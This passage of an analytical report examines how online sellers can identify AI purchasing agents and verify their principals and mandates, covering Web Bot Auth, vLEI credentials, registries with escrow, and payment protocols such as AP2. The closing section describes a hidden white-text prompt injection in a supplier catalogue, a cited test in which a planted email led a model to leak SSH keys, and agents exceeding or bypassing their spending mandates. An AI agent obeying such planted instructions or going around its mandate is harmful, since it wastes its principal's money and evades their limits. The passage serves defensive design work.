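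Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun to block Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store were told that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. The block shows that a shop can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

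The August ruling may make this harder. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects it to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Such agents send requests from the customer's computer, so a shop has less information to distinguish them by unless they sign their requests.

The case also shows why operators might not identify their agents voluntarily. Perplexity had good reason to expect that a declaration would get its assistant blocked, so it had little to gain from one. The Munich seller, by contrast, wants the order. It could encourage operators to have their agents sign by offering credit or larger orders to those that do. German law and the seller's own terms, not the American ruling, would probably decide whether it could also require a signature.

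### The risk of gatekeepers

Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Cloudflare handles traffic for much of the web and supplies tools for building agents. Visa decides which agents enter its registry. Critics of such schemes fear that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents may use the web. A small operator in Brazil might need an American company's approval before its agent could buy from a German shop. The American company could charge for approval, favour its own agents or take months to reply.

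Defenders can answer that Web Bot Auth itself requires nobody's approval. Anyone who controls a web address can publish a key, and any site can check a signature without an intermediary or earlier dealings with the operator. Meunier and Major also insist that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender, so the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests worse.

This is a good answer for signatures, but a site still has to decide which signers to admit. Meunier and Major leave that decision outside the protocol, and the Munich seller is unlikely to investigate thousands of unfamiliar domains. It will probably accept the default list from whichever company protects its website or processes its payments. If most shops do the same, the companies that supply those lists will have much of the power the critics fear, even though the protocol is open.

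Shops can reduce this risk by accepting several registers and by giving agents that are on none of them another way to buy, such as paying in advance. The registers could publish their criteria and let rejected operators appeal. These measures matter most for operators in countries where the large registers have no office and few customers.

### Agents that sign nothing

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run an agent at home. There is then no company between the user and the shop to require signed requests, and the model's developer can't switch off the copy. The user could still publish a key and sign requests, but Meunier and Major caution that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. They suggest keys that represent a role or a company instead. Fraudsters will prefer not to sign, and honest home users may reasonably prefer the same.

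A site can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. The visitor could be a person, a harmless agent or an attacker. The site can refuse unsigned requests and ask for a signature, but ordinary customers can't supply one. To demand signatures only from agents, the site first has to recognise them, which the telecom carrier could do only after a browser update.

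Shops can instead base their requirements on what a visitor wants to do. The Munich seller could let unsigned agents read its catalogue, and let them buy if they pay in advance. For €48,000 of bearings on credit, it could require a signed order from a company it can identify, whether a person or an agent fills in the form. The payment provider in Singapore may also have verified the payer, even if the seller knows nothing about the agent.

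These requirements don't help when an agent needs nothing that a shop can withhold. An agent can send spam, post false reviews or test stolen passwords without passing a credit check, and its operator has reason to stay hidden. Sites can limit how many requests they accept from one source, but an operator with many addresses can spread the requests among them. Investigators then have to trace the operator through hosting records, payments and network addresses, some of them in other countries.

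## Tying the agent to a responsible person or company

The manufacturer in São Paulo, as the agent's principal, owes the Munich seller €48,000, but the seller may know only that a Californian company runs the purchasing agent. The manufacturer's legal name isn't enough to identify it, as the two companies called Stripe showed. Brazil also gives each company a registration number, but the seller would have to find the right Brazilian register, read the entry in Portuguese and check that the buyer hadn't copied the number from someone else's invoice.

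### A worldwide number for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies an organisation in the same way in every country. The G20 governments called for the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in 2014 to run the system, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*. GLEIF leaves issuing LEIs to 39 other organisations, which check each company's application against sources such as the national company register and publish the company's details.

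The last two characters of an LEI are check digits. Software replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1. The check catches most typing errors but doesn't prevent fraud, because anyone can copy a company's LEI from the public database.

GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026) counts 3,390,204 LEI records. Companies have to renew their LEIs every year, and 35% of the records had lapsed. A lapsed LEI still refers to the right company, but the address and ownership details may be out of date. Coverage varies greatly between countries. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) puts Brazil's total at only about 4,000, so the manufacturer would probably have to apply for an LEI.

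LEIs have spread mainly where regulators require them. Since May 2025, for example, the Bank of England has required financial institutions to include them in payments through CHAPS, its system for large transfers. A factory that buys bearings usually faces no such requirement. GLEIF argues for much wider use and has a financial interest in it, because issuers pay it a fee for every LEI. Those fees came to $18.6 million in 2025.

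### From GLEIF to a named officer

The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a set of digital credentials that tie an LEI to cryptographic keys, which is meant to stop people from using a copied code. GLEIF signs a credential for a "qualified vLEI issuer", which signs one for the company and another for a named officer. The seller can start with the officer's credential and follow the signatures back to GLEIF's key, the trust anchor.

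GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how an officer gets a credential. Suppose the manufacturer wants one for its finance director. The director first proves their identity with documents or an approved national digital identity, such as Brazil's e-CPF. On a live video call, a representative of the company then sends the director a one-off message, which the director signs with their private key to show that the person on the call controls it. Next, the company's representatives sign an authorisation for the issuer. GLEIF can require several of them to sign, so one stolen key may not be enough to get a credential for a false director.

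The issuer confirms for itself that the company's LEI is current, which rules out companies with lapsed records until they renew. It looks up the director's post in an official source, such as the company register, or asks for certified documents if the register doesn't list it. It doesn't accept a page on the company's own website. The issuer then holds a second video call with a new message to sign, and two of its employees must approve the credential.

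The finance director could now sign a statement of the agent's powers, which GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes to call an Agent Mandate Credential. The seller could then trace an order from the agent to a named person in a named company, but would not learn whether that company pays its bills. GLEIF states that a valid vLEI doesn't mean a company is honest or safe to do business with.

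The director also gives up some privacy, because GLEIF publishes the names and titles of officers who hold these credentials. If an officer withdraws consent to publication, the company has to revoke the credential. The loss of privacy is small for a director whose name is already in a public register. For other staff, the company can use a second type of credential, which covers roles it defines itself.

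Few organisations can issue vLEIs. GLEIF's *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) listed eight issuers in November 2025, six in Asia, one in the EU and one in the United States. Another 17 organisations were preparing to join. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* now lists nine issuers, and the only addition is TrustAsia, in October 2026. It doesn't give the number of vLEIs in use. The manufacturer would have to rely on a foreign issuer. If that issuer lost GLEIF's approval, its credentials would become invalid after 90 days.

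The seller has little reason to install software for checking vLEIs until its customers have them, and customers have little reason to get them until sellers check for them. GLEIF has compared this problem to the early years of container shipping, when containers cut loading costs but spread slowly because ports, ships and railways all had to be rebuilt at the same time.

### The European Business Wallet

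A proposed EU system, the European Business Wallet, could help the seller with the software. A company would use the wallet to prove its identity, sign documents and exchange official records with public authorities and other companies. EU rules on digital identity already allow a company's identity data to include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).

In February 2026 WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, argued for extending the wallet's trust framework to AI agents. According to GLEIF, the consortium said agents could then act safely and accountably for people, companies and public bodies. It did not propose a technical design, but the argument is reasonable, since a company that already has an official way to prove its identity could use the same system to vouch for its agents.

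The harder choice is who issues the agents' credentials. GLEIF wants companies to be able to grant and change an agent's powers without asking an outside issuer for a new credential each time. Asking each time would be impractical for an operator that starts forty instances in a morning. But if companies issue the credentials, the seller has to rely on internal controls that it can't inspect. Outside issuers could issue them instead, much as they do for digital certificates today, but that would be slower and more expensive. For short-lived agents, GLEIF's approach seems more practical, provided an outside issuer has checked the company and the officer who signs.

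The wallet would be of limited use in the bearings purchase because the buyer is in Brazil. GLEIF argues that the wallet should accept several kinds of identifier so that it also works with companies outside the EU. That would benefit GLEIF, but also a German exporter.

### Identity wallets for individuals

When the principal is a private person, such as someone using an agent to book a flight, they can prove their identity with a national digital ID. Some of these IDs reveal more personal information than others. Brazil's e-CPF is a digital certificate that contains the holder's name and taxpayer number, so a site that receives it learns both. Newer digital ID wallets let the holder choose which details to share. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents such a wallet by the end of 2026.

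To let people disclose one fact at a time, the issuer combines each fact aᵢ, such as "over 18", with its own random number rᵢ and computes a hash, hᵢ = H(rᵢ, aᵢ). It then signs the list of hashes. To prove to an airline that a traveller is an adult, the traveller's wallet sends the signed list along with "over 18" and its random number. The airline recomputes that hash and finds it on the list. It can't work out the other facts from their hashes because it doesn't have their random numbers. If the issuer hashed the facts alone, the airline could find the traveller's date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matched.

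The signed list can still identify the traveller. If the wallet sends the same list to an airline and a clinic, they can compare copies and see that they share a customer. A wallet can avoid this by collecting a batch of credentials with different random numbers and using each only once. The issuer could still link the two uses if the airline and the clinic both handed over their copies. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the wallet prove that it has a valid credential without showing it, can prevent the issuer from doing this too.

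None of this proves that the traveller sent the agent. To prove that, the traveller has to sign a statement that includes the agent's public key. Giving the agent standing access to the wallet would be much riskier, because a hijacked agent could then present the traveller's identity anywhere.

### Proof that a person exists

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks each applicant once, for example with a passport or an eye scan, and tries not to give anyone a second credential. The holder's device stores a secret number k. For each website, the device computes a pseudonym, p = F(k, site), where F is a function whose output looks random. The device then proves that k belongs to a valid credential without revealing k. The person has the same pseudonym each time they return to a forum but a different one at another forum,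 and the two can't be matched without k.

An agent could present its user's pseudonym. The forum could then allow each person five agents, say, or ban the person behind an abusive agent so that starting a new one would not help. This is a good defence against one person running ten thousand fake accounts. It does little for the Munich seller, because a pseudonym doesn't identify whom to invoice.

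### A pseudonym with a name behind it

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from their August workshop that would hide the principal's name in ordinary dealings but let someone find it after harm occurs. The agent first registers with a third-party registry, which records the person or company legally responsible for it.

The registry then provides a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty gets a different identifier, so the Munich seller and the Singapore payment provider would have different strings for the same agent. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little by itself but can be traced to the owner through a registry, although a plate, unlike a pairwise identifier, is the same for everyone who sees it.

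A third-party registry also holds an agent profile. One part, a "bill of materials", lists the agent's models, the evaluations they have gone through and the company that provides the agent. Other parts identify the principal, what the agent may do and who approved it. The profile can also include industry-specific details or a general description of the agent's goals. The agent can let a counterparty query some or all of the profile.

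The counterparty decides how much to check. A seller might check nothing for a prepaid order. For a small order on credit, it might only confirm that the identifier exists, which shows that a registry can find somebody responsible. For €48,000 on credit, the seller would ask for the principal's name and proof of the agent's authority, so the pseudonym would no longer hide the principal's identity from the seller.

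The last part of the design is escrow, in which a neutral third party would hold sensitive data, including the link between the identifier and the principal, and disclose it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. Escrow matters most to people who never had a chance to ask for the principal's name, such as a restaurant owner whose business suffers from an agent's false reviews.

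Hadfield and colleagues argue that the design needs no new legislation or government body and could start with existing protocols. Companies could begin to register agents voluntarily. But with pairwise identifiers, each forum that an agent spammed would have a different identifier for it, so the forums couldn't trace the spam to one agent by comparing reports. The registry would have to collect the complaints and match them itself.

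### Whose court opens the escrow

Suppose another agent floods shopping sites with false reviews of the Munich seller's bearings. The agent's principal is in Brazil, and its registry and the escrow are in the United States. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify which country's legal process would count.

American courts would have the most power to open the escrow, because they can compel a registry in the United States to hand over the name. A German court might find the reviews unlawful, but it can't easily enforce an order against a company with no presence in Germany. German civil courts also generally need a named defendant, so the seller may need the name before it can sue there.

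The seller could ask an American federal court to order disclosure under Section 1782, a law that covers evidence for foreign cases that are under way or seriously planned. The court can refuse. Once a case exists in Germany, the German court could instead send a request through the Hague Evidence Convention, which both countries have joined. Either route takes time and lawyers, and a small business could easily spend more on finding the name than it lost to the reviews.

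If the registry were in the EU and the victim in the United States, the obstacle would be EU data protection law. Under that law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data needs the backing of an international agreement, unless another legal ground allows the disclosure. A principal who expects complaints therefore has a reason to choose a registry in a country that is slow to cooperate.

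The registry could make this easier for victims by including a term, agreed to by the principal when it registers an agent, that the registry will obey disclosure orders from courts in the victim's country. The seller could then seek a disclosure order from a court in Munich. But the same term would help a government that controls its courts to unmask a critic whose agent had published something unwelcome.

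A registry could publish a list of countries whose orders it accepts, notify the principal and allow time for an objection. Victims in countries not on the list would have to go through the courts in the registry's home country. This is probably the best compromise for companies, which have less to fear from being named. For individuals, a court in the registry's home country should probably review every request.

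Splitting the escrow would make it harder for one government to force disclosure. The registry could encrypt the name with a key s and give a share of the key to one holder in each of three countries. To make the shares, it picks a random number a, defines the line f(x) = s + ax, and gives the holders f(1), f(2) and f(3), with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. Any two holders can calculate the line and recover s = f(0), but one holder alone learns nothing about s. However, the victim would then have to satisfy the legal requirements of two countries to obtain the name.

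### Tracking and surveillance

Flanagan is particularly concerned that identifiers will let different services link a person's activities. An agent may also reveal more than a web browser does. An airline website might learn from a browser that somebody looked at flights, but an agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a medical condition and a tight budget.

Pairwise identifiers prevent services from linking these activities by identifier, but the services can still link them by comparing names, delivery addresses and payment cards. Web tracking has followed a similar course. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the Safari browser has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020, and predicts that companies will find other ways to identify users across sites. So the correlation objection still applies, although pairwise identifiers avoid making the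 problem worse.

The agent profile could make an agent easier to identify. If a million agents share 100,000 equally common combinations of model, provider and permissions, each combination fits only ten agents on average. A delivery city might then be enough to pick out one. The registry can reduce this risk by answering questions with yes or no. GLEIF describes ways to prove that a spending limit is high enough without revealing the limit. This would also protect the manufacturer's bargaining position, since a seller who knows that the agent can spend €50,000 has less reason to accept €48,000.

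If every seller queries the registry before accepting an order, the registry may also learn whom the manufacturer buys from and how often. The agent could instead carry a signed statement from the registry, valid for an hour, that sellers can check without contacting anyone. This largely solves the privacy problem, but a revocation could take up to an hour to take effect.

Governments could also use agent IDs for surveillance. An authority that certified every agent as safe might demand to see each agent's instructions and what it knows about its user, which could include illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The workshop's registry needs much less information, mainly the name of someone responsible. Its optional description of an agent's aims would expose some of the same private information, so personal agents should be able to leave it out.

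Escrow doesn't answer this objection. It protects the name from other companies, but a government that writes the laws and controls the courts can satisfy any due-process requirement. In such a country, the only reliable protection is for the registry not to have the data, and then victims can't get the name either.

Some critics would require IDs only for agents that belong to companies and governments. This would protect most people's privacy but exempt a fraudster who runs an agent at home. Hadfield and colleagues recommend requirements that depend on what the agent does. These are harder to avoid and could still let personal agents read websites or buy train tickets anonymously. However, they may also mean that people who don't use agents have to prove they are human.

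### When the name is little help

A shell company can pass every check. Someone could set up a company with no assets, obtain an LEI and a vLEI, and have an agent order €48,000 of bearings on credit from each of ten sellers. All the signatures would be valid. By the time the first invoice was due, the owner could have resold all the bearings, worth €480,000, and closed the company.

Under GLEIF's special rules for companies with only one authorised signer, the same person authorises and receives the officer's credential, so the issuer provides the only outside check. The LEI database won't necessarily reveal who profits from a company. According to GLEIF, it records parent relationships for 140,602 LEIs, about 4% of the total. Other companies can give a reason for not naming a parent, such as being owned by individuals. A seller still needs a credit report, a deposit or a bank guarantee before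 it ships on credit. If countries allow AI agents to run companies, shell companies may become even easier to operate.

In other cases, the person is real but someone else is using their identity. A student might rent out a personhood credential, or a retired accountant might accept a monthly fee to be a company's director on paper. Video calls in the vLEI process show who controls the key that day, but the director can hand over the device the next morning. GLEIF bans video filters and avatars on these calls, but face-swapping software is designed to go unnoticed. Asking for a national digital identity as well makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't help if the identity's real owner is cooperating.

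Sometimes the principal does not know about the agent. An employee of the manufacturer might set one up in the company's name without permission, or a thief might use the finance director's key. The seller would trace the credentials to a real company whose managers did not know about the order for bearings until the invoice arrived. GLEIF's rules make a company liable when its official representatives misuse their credentials, but are less clear about who is liable when a thief uses them.

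The workshop's design has a similar gap, because Hadfield and colleagues have the agent tie itself to a principal through the registry but don't specify how the principal confirms the link. The registry should contact the principal using details from an independent source, such as the company register, because a dishonest agent could supply a false address. It should also let principals see every agent registered in their name. The seller can take a similar precaution by sending a confirmation of the €48,000 order to the manufacturer's publicly listed address and waiting for a reply before shipping.

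## Stating what the agent is allowed to do

Even if the Munich seller knows that the purchasing agent belongs to the manufacturer in São Paulo, the manufacturer may have sent it only to compare prices. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a seller should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the specific action.

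### From an instruction to a signed grant

One design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user signs in with an OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens. An ID token describes the user, as in an ordinary sign-in, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which states what the agent may do and until when. It also includes references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so a thief who copied it couldn't attach it to a different agent, whose agent-ID token would have a different hash.

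If the manufacturer instead wrote the limits into the agent's instructions, the seller wouldn't see them and the agent might misread them. South and colleagues conclude that plain language isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard. They suggest having a language model translate the instructions into structured rules. The user would correct and approve these rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. This works best for rules about which resources, such as folders or accounts, the agent may use. It is harder for open-ended tasks, since software can check whether an order exceeds €50,000 but not whether the agent negotiated well. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to later work.

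A token can also list what an agent is unable to do. In one scenario, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal that treats it as able to use everything in a patient's file. The agent reads only text, so it misses a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent's recommendation is incomplete. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

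Nearly two years later, the IETF has many proposals for delegating authority to agents but no finished standard. Of the 32 agent drafts counted at the June meeting, the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) list seven under delegation. One participant complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. The working group on identities for running software adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, and replaced it in September with its own draft. Kasselman and colleagues apply existing standards to agents and define no new protocol. Kumar (2026) proposes rules for passing on limited authority through OAuth, but leaves payments and records of spending to other specifications. A server following those rules would still need another way to enforce the manufacturer's monthly limit.

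### The manufacturer's mandate

Written out field by field, the mandate for the bearings might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The manufacturer, with its company number |
| Agent | The purchasing agent's public key |
| Actions | Place orders and pay for them |
| Goods | Ball and roller bearings (customs heading 8482) |
| Limit per order | €50,000, including freight and taxes |
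| Limit per month | €200,000 per calendar month, for all copies and sub-agents together |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, end of day in São Paulo |
| Right to delegate | At most two further agents in a row, with equal or narrower limits |
| Status | A web address that shows whether the manufacturer has revoked the mandate |

The extra detail prevents disputes over what the spending limit covers and when the permission ends. If the bearings cost €48,000 and freight costs €2,500, the order is within the limit if only goods count, but over it if freight counts too. If the permission ends on 31 March, an order placed at 21:00 that day in São Paulo reaches the seller in Munich at 2:00 on 1 April. A seller that used its own calendar would refuse an order that the manufacturer had allowed.

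Some limits also work only in combination with others. An agent could split a €90,000 purchase into two orders of €45,000, each below the limit per order. The monthly limit restricts this, but an agent could still place four €48,000 orders on 31 January and four more on 1 February, spending €384,000 in two days. If the manufacturer can't afford that, it should limit spending over any 30-day period instead of each calendar month.

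### From the finance director to the payment provider

GLEIF's proposed Agent Mandate Credential would add such a mandate to the vLEI chain, which links a company's credentials to those of a named officer. The manufacturer's finance director would sign the mandate, which would set out the permitted actions, spending limits, approved counterparties and dates. The director would also create the agent's identifier under their own, linking the agent to a responsible person from the start.

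To pay for bearings, the agent sends the Singapore payment provider an instruction along with the company's credential, the director's credential and the mandate. The provider verifies the whole chain, checks that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with the limits before it sends any money. The agent never handles the manufacturer's bank login, because the provider keeps its payment credentials to itself. The agent signs a record of each action.

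If the finance director left the company and the issuer revoked their credential, the chain would no longer verify. The agent would have to stop buying until another officer signed a new mandate. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the agent from buying under a former director's authority.

The Californian operator probably holds the agent's private key, so a dishonest employee there could place orders within the mandate. GLEIF points out that whoever holds the key can be hacked or legally compelled to use it. For payments between companies, GLEIF prefers the buyer to run the agent on its own systems. That would suit a large manufacturer with a good security team, but a small one is likely to keep using an outside operator.

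The credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has not settled the exact format or whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent, and payment providers have no standard interface for receiving the credential.

### Buying while the user is away

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, mainly for consumer purchases. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides permission into two parts. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate shows the payment network and the credential provider (the company that supplies the card or account details) what the agent may pay.

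If the user is present, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price. The user reviews it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, and approves both mandates for that exact purchase.

A user who will be away approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. Later, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant then verifies the signatures, confirms that the closed mandate contains the hash of its checkout, and checks the order against the limits. AP2 requires ordinary code for all these checks because the agent itself is a potential attacker.

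To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting another mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of the mandates that agents have used.

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, works in much the same way but has three layers of signatures. The credential provider signs a credential for the user that lasts about a year. The user signs limits for the agent with the key named in that credential, and these limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the final purchase with a signature that lasts about five minutes. It signs one version for the payment network and another for the merchant, so that each receives only the information it needs. The manufacturer's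 mandate runs until 31 March, so the finance director would have to sign new limits at least every 30 days.

These signatures come from a cardholder. Verifiable Intent's first layer contains details such as an email address and the last four digits of a card, which wouldn't show the Munich seller that the signer is a finance director with power to commit the company. GLEIF's mandate would show this, so it suits a large order between companies better. The card protocols are more practical for household purchases because shoppers already have cards.

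After a purchase under AP2, the seller can produce its signed checkout, the user's limits, the agent's closed mandate and a receipt. Together they show that the user's key was used to approve these limits for this agent, and that the agent's key was used to accept this exact order. The seller doesn't normally hold the Payment Mandate, so it has to get it from the agent, the credential provider, the network or the payment processor. AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep it or how the seller obtains it. The Verifiable Intent specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, although Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promises that its audit trail will help to resolve disputes quickly and fairly.

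The evidence is weaker if the user didn't sign. AP2's *Flow Examples* include a version in which the agent's provider signs the open mandate with its own key. In the bearings purchase, the seller would then have a statement from the Californian company that the manufacturer had agreed, but no signature from the manufacturer.

The signatures also do not prove that the agent bought the right product. Verifiable Intent lets software enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but it treats descriptions such as brand and size as information only. An agent could buy bearings of the wrong diameter and still pass every check.

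### Narrower at every step

The purchasing agent may ask other agents to help. An agent should be able to pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it has. If a parent agent P gives authority to a child agent C, then

actions(C) ⊆ actions(P), limits(C) ≤ limits(P), expiry(C) ≤ expiry(P).

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent at another company to find small bearings and lets it spend up to €20,000 per order and €60,000 a month until 31 January 2027. The sourcing agent passes part of this authority to a negotiating agent, with limits of €5,000 per order and €15,000 a month until 31 December 2026. Each grant is narrower than the one before, so the seller can accept an order for €4,000.

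Suppose the sourcing agent writes €25,000 into the negotiating agent's grant. That is below the manufacturer's €50,000 but above the €20,000 that the sourcing agent had. The seller should refuse any order under this grant. To catch the excess, it has to compare each grant with the one directly before it, because comparing only with the original mandate would miss it.

Ordinary access tokens don't give the seller enough information to make this comparison. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single grant from a user to an agent well, but not a chain of grants. The OAuth Token Exchange standard lets a token list the agents in a chain. However, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this list leaves out the limits at each step. The authorisation server also writes the list without confirmation from the agent that delegated the task. The seller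 would learn that the sourcing agent was involved, but not that its limit was €20,000. A server that checked this limit would refuse to issue the €25,000 token, but the seller can't tell whether the server did so.

In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) proposes that the agent present all the grants together. Each grant includes the hash of its parent, so nobody can replace the parent with a more generous one. The seller checks the signatures, hashes, limits and expiry dates, and makes the final agent prove that it controls the key named in its grant. The seller rejects any child grant that omits one of its parent's limits, since a missing limit would mean unlimited spending. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, another individual IETF draft, takes a similar approach, and Asor intends the two to converge.

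The seller should also confirm that each grant's holder signed the next one. Asor's steps require a valid signature on every token but don't explicitly require it to come from the key named in the parent token. Without this check, the sourcing agent could copy the manufacturer's original token, write itself a €50,000 grant as a direct child of that token, and sign it.

Even a chain that narrows correctly can exceed the monthly limit. If the purchasing agent gives five sourcing agents €60,000 a month each, every grant is below the €200,000 limit, but together they allow €300,000. The purchasing agent also keeps its own authority after it delegates. Asor's format doesn't limit how many children an agent may have and leaves that decision to whoever issues the tokens. The purchasing agent could stay within the limit by giving each sourcing agent €40,000 and buying nothing itself, but a hijacked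 agent wouldn't follow that plan.

Revocation needs similar care when agents share helpers. If the manufacturer withdraws the sourcing agent's authority, the negotiating agent should lose any authority it received through the sourcing agent, but it may also have a separate grant from the purchasing agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that removes one link and keeps a shared agent's access as long as another valid path remains.

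### Checking the order against the month's spending

A mandate doesn't change after the finance director signs it, but circumstances do. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, writes the decision to accept a request as

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false,

where C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the agent controls them and Δ the chain of grants. P is the verifier's policy and S the latest information on revocation. The agent can send C, π and Δ with its order, but P and S have to come from elsewhere. So does the amount that the manufacturer's agents have already spent this month.

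Let u be the amount spent this month and r the amount reserved for orders that someone has approved but nobody has yet paid. An order of a euros passes if

a ≤ 50,000 and u + r + a ≤ 200,000.

Suppose u is €150,000, r is zero and two agents each order €48,000 of bearings at the same moment. Either order alone brings the total to €198,000, but both together bring it to €246,000. The system therefore has to reserve the first €48,000 before it considers the second order.

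GLEIF names five candidates for running this check. The manufacturer's bank already screens payments and has a recognised legal role, but banks have been slow to build systems for agents. The payment network could run the check quickly, though this would concentrate power in the network, and it is unclear which rules would apply across borders. GLEIF itself or a vLEI issuer could offer a neutral service, but none exists at scale. A payment startup could set one up fastest, but would duplicate existing work. The manufacturer could run the check on its own systems, which would give it the most control but would be too demanding for many small companies.

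The manufacturer's own system seems the best place to check the monthly limit, because a bank or payment provider has records of only the payments that pass through it. The system should send the seller a signed and dated approval, so that the manufacturer can't later deny having given one. Small companies could leave the check to a bank if they pay for all their purchases through it.

For sales on credit, the mandate check has to happen before the seller accepts the order. The bearings order gives the manufacturer thirty days to pay, so if the Singapore provider checks the mandate only at payment, the seller may have shipped the goods weeks earlier.

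Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, wants sellers to be able to decide on each order without contacting the buyer's systems. This avoids delays and outages, but a seller can't calculate the manufacturer's total spending by itself. One workaround is to give the agent a separate monthly allowance of €50,000 for each of four sellers. Each seller then only has to add up its own orders, but the agent can't move unused money from one seller to another.

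How long verification takes depends on how up to date the information has to be. GLEIF estimates that verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond with stored keys and revocation data, but several seconds if the system has to fetch everything again. The seller of €48,000 of bearings can easily wait a few seconds. The wait is harder to justify for automated payments averaging about $0.39 on one blockchain network that GLEIF describes.

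Even with current spending and revocation data, the check may miss a change in the buyer's needs. For example, an hour before the order, the manufacturer might have lost the contract that required the bearings. A draft submitted to the IETF criticizes Verifiable Intent for this, because its limits don't tie an order to conditions when the agent acts.

Under Reece's requirements, the manufacturer's mandate could require a person to approve any order above, say, €30,000, and no sub-agent could remove that condition. Each approval would cover one exact order and work only once. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading them, so the threshold shouldn't be too low.

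### Orders that nobody wanted

An agent can place an unwanted order without exceeding its mandate. Suppose a dishonest supplier uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction in its online catalogue for agents to ignore other suppliers and buy 400 bearings at €120 each. If the agent obeys, the €48,000 order is within the limits and all the signatures are valid.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection among the main ways to attack agents. Agents that deal with the public are more exposed to it, including purchasing agents, which constantly read web pages written by strangers.

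O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reports that when researchers tested a similar attack, a single email containing planted instructions led a model to hand over SSH keys, which give access to servers, in up to 80% of trials, without any action by the user. That figure is the highest rate and measures key theft, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could redirect a purchase. It is still a serious warning for anyone who stores an agent's signing key where the model can read it.

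One defence is to deny the model access to the signing keys. GLEIF describes a design by the security company Terminal 3 in which any model may plan a purchase, but separate software on secure hardware holds the keys, enforces the limits and signs. A misled model can then only request an order. This prevents theft of the key and blocks a €60,000 order, but it does not block the €48,000 one.

The mandate limits the manufacturer's losses to €200,000 a month. If an attacker controlled the agent unnoticed from the start of December to the end of March, the manufacturer could lose up to €800,000. It could reduce this by approving only suppliers it already knows, but it would then miss better offers from new ones.

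Agents can also break their limits without an attacker. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to the same input, so an agent that kept to its budget in one trial may exceed it in the next. A useful test would run the same purchase many times and count both the attempts to exceed the mandate and the orders that got through. Ordinary code that compares a €60,000 order with a €50,000 limit should stop every such order. A split order is harder to catch because each part is within the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks each session's history and budget so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions.

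All of this works only if the agent has to use its mandate. Reece points out that an agent that also has its principal's login can bypass the mandate. It could sign in to a shop as the finance director and fill in the ordinary order form, and the shop would never see the limits. This is a realistic risk, since most agent orders on Forter's network already go through ordinary web pages. The manufacturer should give the agent its own account, without access to saved passwords or cards.

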